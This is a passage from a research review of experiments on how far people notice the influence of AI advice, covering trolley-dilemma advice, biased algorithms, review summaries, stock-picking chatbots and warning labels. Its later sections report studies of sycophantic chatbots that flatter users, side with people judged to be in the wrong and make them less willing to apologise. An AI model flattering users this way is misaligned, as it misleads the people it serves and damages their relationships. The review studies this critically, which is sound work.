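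This shows that some people's reports were wrong, though perhaps not most. If the gap for ChatGPT and the bridge stayed near 38 points, at least 19% of those participants must have misreported what they would have judged. The comparison can't identify them or explain their mistake. Krügel and colleagues call the influence subconscious, but some people may have wanted to look consistent with the judgment they had already given. Others may have tried to judge the case afresh while ChatGPT's argument was still in their heads.

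Counterfactual questions have advantages over asking people directly whether they changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) tested both kinds of question against randomised experiments on political information. In one test, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Comparing people who had read the accusation with people who hadn't yet seen it showed that it lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats. Yet when asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The Democrats were apparently using the question to say that they disliked him.

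When participants instead guessed how they would have answered in the other group, the estimated effects were a loss of 1.07 points among Republicans and 0.49 among Democrats. These estimates are closer to the truth, though the Republicans' guesses still implied only about half of the real effect, and the Democrats' guesses implied an effect when there was none. Graham and Coppock recommend the counterfactual question, but as a measure of what people believe about their own attitudes. Their experiments also included a group that gave its opinion before seeing the information, which Krügel and colleagues' experiments lacked. With a no-advice group, Krügel and colleagues could have compared people's guesses with real judgments and seen which advice had distorted the guesses more.

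### The 59% who were left out

Krügel and colleagues dropped 1,084 of their 1,851 recruits for failing at least one of the two checks. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to improve the results. But the checks came after the advice, so the people who passed in one group may differ from those who passed in another.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that dropping these subjects can bias an experiment's results in either direction, even when the same share of people fails in every group. The risk grows as more people fail. When they repeated a survey experiment about support for using nuclear weapons, dropping the people who failed made the original study's conclusion look weaker than it was.

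In the trolley experiment, the bias could in principle produce both of the main results. In another invented example, 40 people in each group of 100 approve of pushing, and the advice changes nobody's mind. But people remember advice better when they agree with it, so 60% of those who agree pass the check and only 30% of those who disagree do. Among people advised to push, 24 who approve and 18 who disapprove pass, so approval in that group is 57%. Among people advised not to push, 12 who approve and 36 who disapprove pass, so approval is 25%. The researchers would see a 32-point gap even though the advice had no influence. Everyone could truthfully say that they would have judged the same without advice, and the reported no-advice judgments would show the same gap.

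Memory this lopsided would be surprising a few minutes after reading a short text. Many of the people who failed probably just skimmed the page. If so, the results may be right for attentive readers but too large for the whole sample. Results for all 1,851 recruits would help settle this, but the article covers only the 767. The 2025 follow-up found similar percentages among 1,269 new participants, but it excluded people in the same way, so it would share any such bias. The evidence that people misjudged ChatGPT's influence is still good, but weaker than a randomised experiment would normally provide.

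### Decisions that advice did not move

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan and added two non-moral decisions. First, 111 people answered without advice. Ikeda then randomly assigned 1,814 others to read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert, although GPT-4 wrote all of it. Each person faced one decision, and Ikeda analysed the answers of all 1,814.

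| Decision | Choices without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever to save five people and kill one | 50.5% approved | Moved answers in both directions |
| Push someone off a bridge to save five | 22.5% approved | No detectable effect |
| Take ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year | About half chose each | Moved answers, except when ChatGPT recommended the money now |
| Choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | Recommending the man raised his share; recommending the woman did little |

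The bridge result conflicts with the American one. Each version of the advice went to about 113 people, enough to detect anything close to a 38-point gap. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome people's strong feelings about pushing someone, perhaps especially in Japan. But the two studies also gave different advice and differed in how they treated people who hadn't taken it in. If the American exclusions inflated the effect, we would expect a smaller one without them. The switch result is more reassuring, since advice influenced people's judgments in both countries.

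The comparison with no advice is weaker than the comparison between the two directions of advice, because the 111 people who received no advice took a separate survey a few weeks earlier, along with several other questionnaires.

Ikeda also asked people what they would have chosen without the advice, but counted anyone who had actually chosen differently as having changed because of the advice. People who often doubt their decisions were more likely to count as changed, but people who trust AI were not.

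This analysis measures perceived influence, because it takes the answers to the counterfactual question at face value, although Krügel and colleagues had found that such answers can be wrong. People who doubt their decisions may be easier to sway, or they may just be readier to say that they could have chosen differently. Ikeda could have used the same data to help decide between these explanations, by comparing what people who read opposite advice said they would have chosen without it, as Krügel and colleagues did.

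### Whether reasons matter

In the 2025 follow-up, Krügel and colleagues kept ChatGPT's recommendation on the bridge dilemma but removed its argument for some participants, and found no clear change in the advice's influence. With the argument, 70% approved of pushing when ChatGPT recommended it and 27% when it recommended against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, a difference well within chance.

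People rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the argument made no detectable difference to their judgments. Those who followed the advice also found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues think that people take any available way out of a dilemma and find reasons afterwards, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend moral answers they never gave. If so, a user who says "I followed it because the argument was good" may be giving a reason they found afterwards. However, the researchers collected the ratings only after the judgments, so they didn't observe people's reasons as they were deciding.

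Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to a control group or to one of three groups that heard other answers before giving their own to 18 moral dilemmas. One group heard answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. The other two heard answers from a supposed AI system, actually recordings in a robotic voice. One version of the AI gave only its answers, and the other added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers the groups heard went against the control group's majority view.

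People rated each action on a five-point scale. Venerina and colleagues calculated how far these ratings were from a predicted answer and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that did, and 1.12 with the human group. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. These distances are hard to interpret because the paper derives the predicted answers from the control group, and being close to the control group would normally show independence. The conclusion makes sense only if the distances are from the scripted answers.

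If that is right, the disagreement with Krügel and colleagues may come from differences between the tasks. People may welcome a single recommendation on a hard dilemma without reasons, but they probably need reasons when a robotic voice gives one strange answer after another. Several people who heard the AI's answers without reasons told interviewers that it must be badly trained.

Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each of the three groups and asked, among other things, whether their final answers had felt like their own or as if the group or the AI had prompted them. This question is about perceived autonomy, and the researchers didn't ask a counterfactual one. Participant 75, who had heard the AI's reasons, said there had been "something of a hint" but also "I felt that the authorship was mine". Participant 71 said that choosing would have been harder without the AI. These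 people noticed the AI's help and still felt that they had decided for themselves, which may be an accurate description of taking advice. Venerina and colleagues offer the interviews as illustrations and didn't analyse them systematically.

They also write that people who heard the AI's reasons were more satisfied with their answers than the other groups. They give no figures for this, and the questionnaires they describe measured mood and mental effort, neither of which differed between the groups. The claim is worth following up because, if it is true, a company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could mistake greater influence for better help.

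Some claims about awareness rest on even less direct evidence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated harshly and a stricter view of acts they had rated mildly. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle on their own, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

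Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but they did not ask participants about this. They base the conclusion on the fact that participants found this chatbot no more or less likable and convincing than one that made neutral conversation. People can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to change their minds.

### Whether expertise helps

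Krügel and colleagues hope that firmer moral convictions would make people less dependent on a chatbot's advice. None of these experiments tested people with professional training in ethics. The closest evidence comes from studies that tested whether philosophers are influenced by the order of the questions, which most people would agree should make no difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about moral cases about as much as it affected other people's.

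*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, to look for philosophers who were less affected by the order of the cases. Everyone judged the switch case and a second case in which someone deliberately puts a person in the trolley's path, by pushing them or opening a trapdoor. Across the whole sample, people rated hitting the switch at 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) if they saw it first, and at 4.2 if they saw it second.

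Order also affected whether people thought the two cases were morally equivalent. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated them the same when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift could be due to chance, as there were only 99 of them, but they showed no sign of being more resistant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

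Before the survey ended, philosophers who knew the trolley problem said whether they had expertise on it and whether they had held a stable opinion before taking part. About 20% of all the philosophers claimed expertise and 40% a stable opinion. The order effects were no smaller in either group. Many of these philosophers may still have been right about themselves, since a group's average can shift without everyone's judgment changing. Modest differences were also hard to detect in these smaller groups. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who remained inclined to think that enough expertise must help. Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

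Among these philosophers, those who claimed a stable opinion were no steadier in their judgments than the others. Their claim is much like saying that one would have judged the same without advice, although advice is easier to spot than the order of two questions, and a trained ethicist may well see the weakness in a chatbot's argument.

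## Experiments that compare felt influence with measured influence

Krügel and colleagues could only compare groups, because each participant read a single piece of advice. When the same person deals with several sources, researchers can measure how much each one influenced them, ask which one they think influenced them most, and see which sources' influence they overestimate or underestimate.

### Judging moving dots

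In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a task with correct answers. They showed 120 people a cloud of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage were moving from left to right. Each person did 30 rounds alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms, whose order varied. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. The noisy one made errors of about the same size, but its answers were too low as often as they were too high.

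In each round, people first gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight it should have against the algorithm's estimate in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after that. Because they couldn't copy it in the same round, any effect on their own estimates had to come from earlier rounds.

Working alone, people overestimated rightward movement by 0.62 points on average, which could be due to chance. With the biased algorithm, they overestimated it by 2.66 points. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48, while the noisy one had no detectable effect on bias or error. In a follow-up, another 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm, and their bias grew to about 5 points.

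At the end, participants answered the question "To what extent were your responses influenced by the responses of algorithm A?" on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered the same question about B and C. They rated the accurate algorithm about 1.1 points more influential than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot argue that the two had influenced participants equally, so participants must have underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

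### Whether the two algorithms were equally influential

This argument depends on measuring increases in bias and increases in accuracy on the same scale. Glickman and Sharot tried two scales and found no significant difference on either, but neither works well.

One was to divide each person's change in bias by their original bias, and their change in error by their original error. This is a problem because most people had little bias to begin with. A 2-point rise counts as +2,000% for someone who started 0.1 points too high and −2,000% for someone who started 0.1 points too low. Errors started at around 15 points, so typical changes in accuracy come out near 10%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −1.44 to 1.90. If these are proportions, the bias effect could have been more than 100 percentage points larger or smaller than the accuracy effect.

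The other method was to calculate how many standard deviations a person's bias with each of the three algorithms lay from that person's average. Glickman and Sharot did the same for accuracy, then compared the biased algorithm's score for bias with the accurate algorithm's score for accuracy. With only three numbers, such scores reflect the pattern of the effect but not its size. A person with biases of 0, 0 and 1 gets the same scores as a person with biases of 0, 0 and 20. The result suggests that the biased and accurate algorithms each stood out from the other two about equally clearly, but not that their effects were equally large.

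A cruder calculation supports their conclusion better. The biased algorithm's answers were 25 points too high, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points, or 8% of that. The accurate algorithm could have removed an average error of 15 points but removed about 1.5, or 10%. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice. If we use the rounds with the noisy algorithm as the baseline instead, both figures are about 6%. These effects are small and have wide margins of error, but we see no sign of a difference that would explain the gap in the ratings.

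Comparing the biased algorithm with the noisy one avoids most of this difficulty. Only the biased one detectably changed people's estimates, yet people rated the two about equally influential. The ratings differed by roughly 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The participants may still have answered accurately, because they were asked about "your responses" without being told which ones, and the weights they chose for the joint answers were responses too. Someone who gave the accurate algorithm more weight could truthfully say that it had influenced them more.

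Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that an AI can influence people in an obvious way and also in a way they may not notice. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time, which they could hardly have missed. Their initial answers also drifted toward the AI's bias, but they would have had to keep count to notice. They called 51% of the sets "more sad" in the first block of rounds with the AI and 61% in the last, although the true figure was 50%.

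### Product reviews and AI summaries

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants read Amazon's description of each product and rated how they felt about it and how likely they were to buy it. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, rated the product again, saw the other source and rated it once more. Each person saw every combination of favourable and unfavourable sources across the four products. The researchers wrote the AI summaries that Amazon didn't have by reversing the verdicts in the ones it did, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example.

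In one experiment, researchers measured a source's influence by how far a participant's rating moved in its direction immediately after they saw it. AI summaries moved ratings by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. After each product, participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, and the reviews usually came first.

People ranked the summary and the reviews, and in 67.4% of cases the source they ranked higher also had the larger effect on their willingness to buy. In 27.8% of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had affected them more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. The figures for how they felt about the product were almost the same, at 66.2%, 28.3% and 5.5%.

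Each set adds up to 100%, but neither fits another figure that Wang and colleagues give, which is that the summary had the larger influence in about 27–28% of cases. That is the share of cases in which it had the larger influence and people ranked it lower. It leaves out the cases in which they ranked it higher and were right. People ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and for willingness to buy they were wrong in 4.8%, which leaves 10.8%. The summary would then have been more influential in 38.6% of cases:

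| Willingness to buy | Summary moved them more | Reviews moved them more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the summary higher | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Ranked the reviews higher | 27.8% | 56.6% | 84.4% |
| Total | 38.6% | 61.4% | 100% |

This reconstruction assumes that all the percentages cover the same cases, which they may not. Between 22% and 60% of ratings didn't change, depending on the source and on whether the two sources agreed, so there must have been many ties. The published shares leave no room for ties, and Wang and colleagues don't explain whether they dropped them or counted them as something else. Their results tables don't show which, because they omit these shares.

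Participants were right two thirds of the time, but a person with no insight would have been right in 61.4% of cases by always ranking the reviews higher. If the summary really was more influential in only 28% of cases, that person would have been right in 72%, more often than the participants. The rankings still contain some information. According to the table, people ranked the summary higher in 28% of the cases in which it had influenced them more, compared with 8% of the others. Wang and colleagues also found modest correlations between how highly people ranked a source and how much it had influenced them.

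The bigger problem is that participants ranked helpfulness, not influence. A very negative summary can make someone less likely to buy a camera even if they learn more from a review that explains how the shutter jammed. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI", which is a view about whom to trust. Someone could hold that view even if the summary had just moved their rating by two points.

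The measure of influence can also understate the effect of the later source. If a favourable summary raises someone's rating from 3 to 5, the top of the scale, favourable reviews read afterwards cannot raise it further. The measure then attributes the whole change to the summary, although the reviews might have had the same effect had they come first. This person could reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they confirmed what the summary said. Wang and colleagues conclude that people relied on the summaries without recognising it. That is probably true of some participants, but an unknown part of the 27.8% may not be mistakes. To find out, the researchers would have to ask people which source had changed their rating.

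### Personalised stock advice

Self-reports did better in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), which asked people about influence directly. In the study, 240 Americans with stock-market experience ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and each came with market data, a case for buying and a case against. Participants then discussed the companies with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again.

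The researchers assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, without regard to the participant's own ranking. On average, participants moved nearly half the distance from their first ranking to the chatbot's. If they had ignored the chatbot, their second rankings should have been no closer to its ranking, on average, than their first.

For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, age, income or preference for security. Rahman and colleagues call this context-based personalisation. The chatbot had the same company information for everyone and did not change its assigned ranking to suit the person. The researchers also varied whether it matched its tone to the participant's personality, but matching the tone had no reliable effect on rankings.

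Context-based personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also raised the influence people reported. Their average agreement with three statements (about the AI's influence on their final decision, its effect on their ranking, and whether they had taken it into account) rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale, a Cohen's d of 0.41. For movement toward the chatbot's ranking, d was about 0.32, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The reported and measured differences were of roughly similar size.

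Personalisation did not detectably change seven other ratings: the quality of the chatbot's answers, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust in it, and participants' willingness to use it again. A company that collected only these ratings would have missed the effect on decisions. For six of the seven, Rahman and colleagues could rule out differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations. However, they chose this margin after collecting the data, and it is generous, since the difference in perceived influence was barely larger. The exception was likeability, which fell slightly, from 4.19 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, and a larger drop remains possible.

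Higher reports of influence don't prove that people noticed their judgments change. Those who received personalised arguments could tell that the advice was tailored to them, rating it 5.57 out of 7 on this measure, compared with 3.39 in the other group. Some may have reasoned that an argument built around their own life must have influenced them, and so reported more influence whether or not their judgments had changed.

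Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, give some support to this suspicion. In both groups, the gap between the chatbot's first and last choices widened by about 27 points in favour of its first choice. Personalisation raised reported influence but made no difference to this change in ratings. However, one of the three statements asked specifically about the ranking, which personalisation did affect. Comparing each person's reported influence with their own change of ranking would help to separate the two explanations.

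Participants' reports also don't seem to reflect all of the influence. People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved further toward it, partly because they had more room to move. The correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet they reported hardly more influence than the others, with a correlation of 0.12, which could be chance. They also judged the chatbot's ranking less correct. Their doubts evidently didn't stop them from moving toward it, and may have made them less inclined to say that it had influenced them.

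### When reported influence follows approval

In several of these experiments, people attributed more influence to sources they had reason to approve of. Participants who watched dots attributed more influence to the accurate algorithm than to the biased one. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to say that the writing assistant had changed their thinking and argument when it supported the view they remembered holding.

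Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar pattern in conversation. They had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile, with an assistant randomly set to argue for or against it. People rated assistants that shared their opinion as more persuasive, trustworthy, competent and warm. Yet according to Rahman and colleagues, who discuss these results, people changed their opinions most after talking with an assistant that disagreed with them and least after talking with one that agreed.

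Anyone who used these ratings to judge which assistant had changed more minds would have picked the wrong one. The ratings aren't necessarily inaccurate, though, because people who already agree with an assistant can't move much closer to its view, and "persuasive" can describe the quality of an argument as well as its effect on the rater.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that, in debates with a chatbot, people most often called a message persuasive when it used their own stories, but were most likely to change their stance after one that raised the question of sources. One participant rated a message as persuasive and then defended their original view more firmly. The researchers classified the messages rather than assigning them at random, so the messages may not have caused the changes in stance.

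People who trust a chatbot more don't always report being more influenced by it. In the stock experiment, self-described advanced or expert investors rated the chatbot higher for moral trust than less experienced investors did (5.46 compared with 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7) but reported less influence (4.29 compared with 5.14 out of 7). They also changed their rankings less often (38.6% compared with 52.0%), though that difference was not significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. These investors may have known enough to respect the chatbot's reasoning without relying on it.

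### Why the stock-pickers' reports were better

The wording of the question partly explains the different results. Rahman and colleagues asked about the effect on a particular decision, whereas Wang and colleagues asked which source had helped, and Eder and colleagues asked how persuasive the assistant was. But Glickman and Sharot also asked directly about influence and got less accurate answers, so a direct question isn't enough.

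The stock-pickers also had more evidence of the chatbot's influence. The chatbot openly stated its ranking and argued for it, and the screen showed that ranking beside the participant's own first attempt. Participants who then changed their order could see the change and had just read an argument that might explain it. The dot-watchers had no arguments and no running record of their estimates, so they had little chance of noticing a drift of two points. Participants in the 2023 writing experiment read many arguments but had not stated an opinion beforehand, and some apparently misremembered what they used to think.

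The two groups in the stock experiment approved of the chatbot about equally, so approval could not have distorted the main comparison much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's reports can reflect a difference in influence. It doesn't show what people report when they prefer one system but another influences them more. That could easily happen when a company compares two versions of a product, particularly if one flatters its users.

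The experiments differ in all of these ways, as well as in their tasks, so they can't show which difference matters most. Researchers could find out by changing one thing at a time, such as hiding the stock-pickers' first rankings or showing the dot-watchers how their average estimate had changed since they worked alone. If the dot-watchers then reported the biased algorithm's influence more accurately, not having seen that change would have been at least part of the problem.

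## Experiments with flattering chatbots and warning labels

Experiments with flattering chatbots can show what people report when they like one system better than another, which the stock experiment couldn't. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broad form that they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image and not just a factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the answer contradicts the statement but validates the person.

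Flattery is common among chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

### Advice about real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took their side or did not. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

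People who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing (0.22 to 0.75) to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had flattered them.

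In the imagined disputes, outside readers had already decided that the person was in the wrong, so feeling more in the right was a mistake by that standard. The real conflicts are harder to judge because the researchers asked for ambiguous ones and nobody heard the other side. Some people who saw no need to apologise may have been correct.

After the live chats, participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the replies had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the influence of flattery, but people could instead have called a reply objective because it had persuaded them.

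That experiment also varied the supposed source of the advice. Some participants thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had, although the wording was identical. Those who thought it came from an AI rated it lower for quality and trust, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the advice affected their judgments.

None of these ratings measures perceived influence, so they don't show whether participants realised that the chatbot was affecting them. The ratings would still mislead a developer who used them to choose which of the two chatbots better helps people see their own part in a quarrel.

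### Which chatbots people see as biased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues asked about bias directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control and questioned another group's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

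The validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025). The questioning chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

The two instructed chatbots therefore moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, but people saw the validating one as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. Similarly, users of the 2023 writing assistant were less likely to notice a slant toward their own side.

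In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from information. People who talked with the flattering chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked with the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Enjoyment depended instead on validation, so it isn't surprising that people's enjoyment of a conversation was a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

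### Flattery compared with no chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, so their 1.03-point gap could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) criticise this design in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their own experiment included a group that had no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, making 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than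 those in the group without one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would move people further apart.

A chatbot instructed to flatter more brought people together less than a mildly flattering one did, but it did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect and allow for some flattery, and are misled only by more than they are used to. These users' ratings were also more informative than those in the other experiments. They rated the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, perhaps because the alternative was mildly flattering rather than one that told them they were wrong.

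The result weakens the claim that flattery generally makes people hold more firmly to their decisions. It is weaker evidence about quarrels, because people have more pride at stake in them than in most investment puzzles, and the chatbot has only one person's account.

### The 2026 warning-label trial

Legislators have considered requiring warnings on chatbots, partly to protect minors. In June 2026, Cheng and several colleagues reported a test of whether warnings protect people from flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,800 people and analysed the answers of 2,610. Everyone discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The researchers randomly assigned them to one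 of four conditions, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

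The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two labels each lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by d = 0.11, and the impact label also lowered the perceived quality of its answers by d = 0.14. Neither of these two labels detectably changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them.

People's views of their own conduct changed less. The table compares the labels' effects with those of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The first column is a rough conversion from the scale points they reported, based on their confidence intervals and two groups of 400.

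| Outcome (Cohen's d) | Flattering chatbot instead of a disapproving one | Adding the sycophancy label | Adding the impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

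At face value, the two explicit labels removed between a third and two thirds of the extra trust and willingness to return, but only about a seventh of the extra belief in having been right. The sycophancy label may have restored some willingness to repair the conflict, though a change this small could easily be due to chance. The impact label did not restore any of that willingness.

### What the confidence intervals rule out

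Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement smaller than d = 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded improvements that large. Here a positive number means that people became less sure they were right, or more willing to repair the conflict:

| Label | Less sure of being right | More willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
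| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval excludes an improvement larger than 0.20, but only two of the six, both for willingness to repair, stay clearly below 0.15. The basic label's interval for being right ends at 0.15 after rounding. The other three include an improvement that the researchers had said would matter, so it is safer to say that the labels had no reliable effect on judgment than to say that they had no effect.

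The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the difference in statistical significance makes it look. The impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in having been right by 0.09. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The stronger evidence for a gap is that flattery had raised people's belief that they were right about twice as much as it raised their trust, yet the labels reduced that belief less.

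Even this comparison has a weakness, because a perfect warning would return people to what they would have thought without the chatbot, not to what a disapproving chatbot would have led them to think. If flattery accounts for half of the 0.63 gap, in line with the roughly equal and opposite effects in Rathje and colleagues' political experiment, the explicit labels would have removed a little over a quarter of flattery's influence, and the upper limit of 0.20 would be nearly two thirds of it. The trial can't test that assumption because everyone in it talked with a flattering chatbot.

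The labels probably left most of the influence intact, and the fall in trust is not evidence that they protected people. A company that tested the sycophancy label by asking about trust would find that users had become warier of its chatbot. Their belief that they had been right in the quarrel might still have hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels could give a false sense of protection. They didn't measure whether users felt protected, but a regulator who looked only at the trust ratings could easily get the impression that users were protected.

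### Why a label might lower trust but not change minds

The first of Ibrahim and colleagues' three explanations is that labels affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits the finding that the labels did not change those feelings. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also found, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, that sycophantic AI gives people emotional support straight away. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment is evidence against this explanation, at least for politics, because validation without facts did not make views more extreme.

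The second explanation is that people accept the warning but think it applies to others. Participants in the trolley experiment were also more willing to say that advice had swayed others than that it had swayed themselves. The sycophancy label makes this easy because it warns only that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong. Someone who believes they were right in a quarrel can accept this warning and still conclude that the chatbot agreed with them because they were right.

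Third, a label may make people feel that they understand how the system works and so rely on it more, which would offset some of the warning's benefit. Asking participants how well they understood the chatbot would help test this, but the trial's published measures don't include such a question.

Missing information could also explain the result. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. A banner, like the warnings about writing assistants, doesn't supply that information, so a reader could distrust the chatbot and still not know how the other person saw the conflict. If this is the main problem, a chatbot that asked about the other person would help more than a stronger warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having models offer several perspectives, or ask questions before validating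 a user.

### Warnings that did reduce influence

One could object that the trial's labels were too weak, and that a fuller, better-timed or more personal warning would work. In theory, knowing about flattery should help. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), perfectly rational users who suspected that a chatbot was sycophantic became trapped in false beliefs much less often than those who did not.

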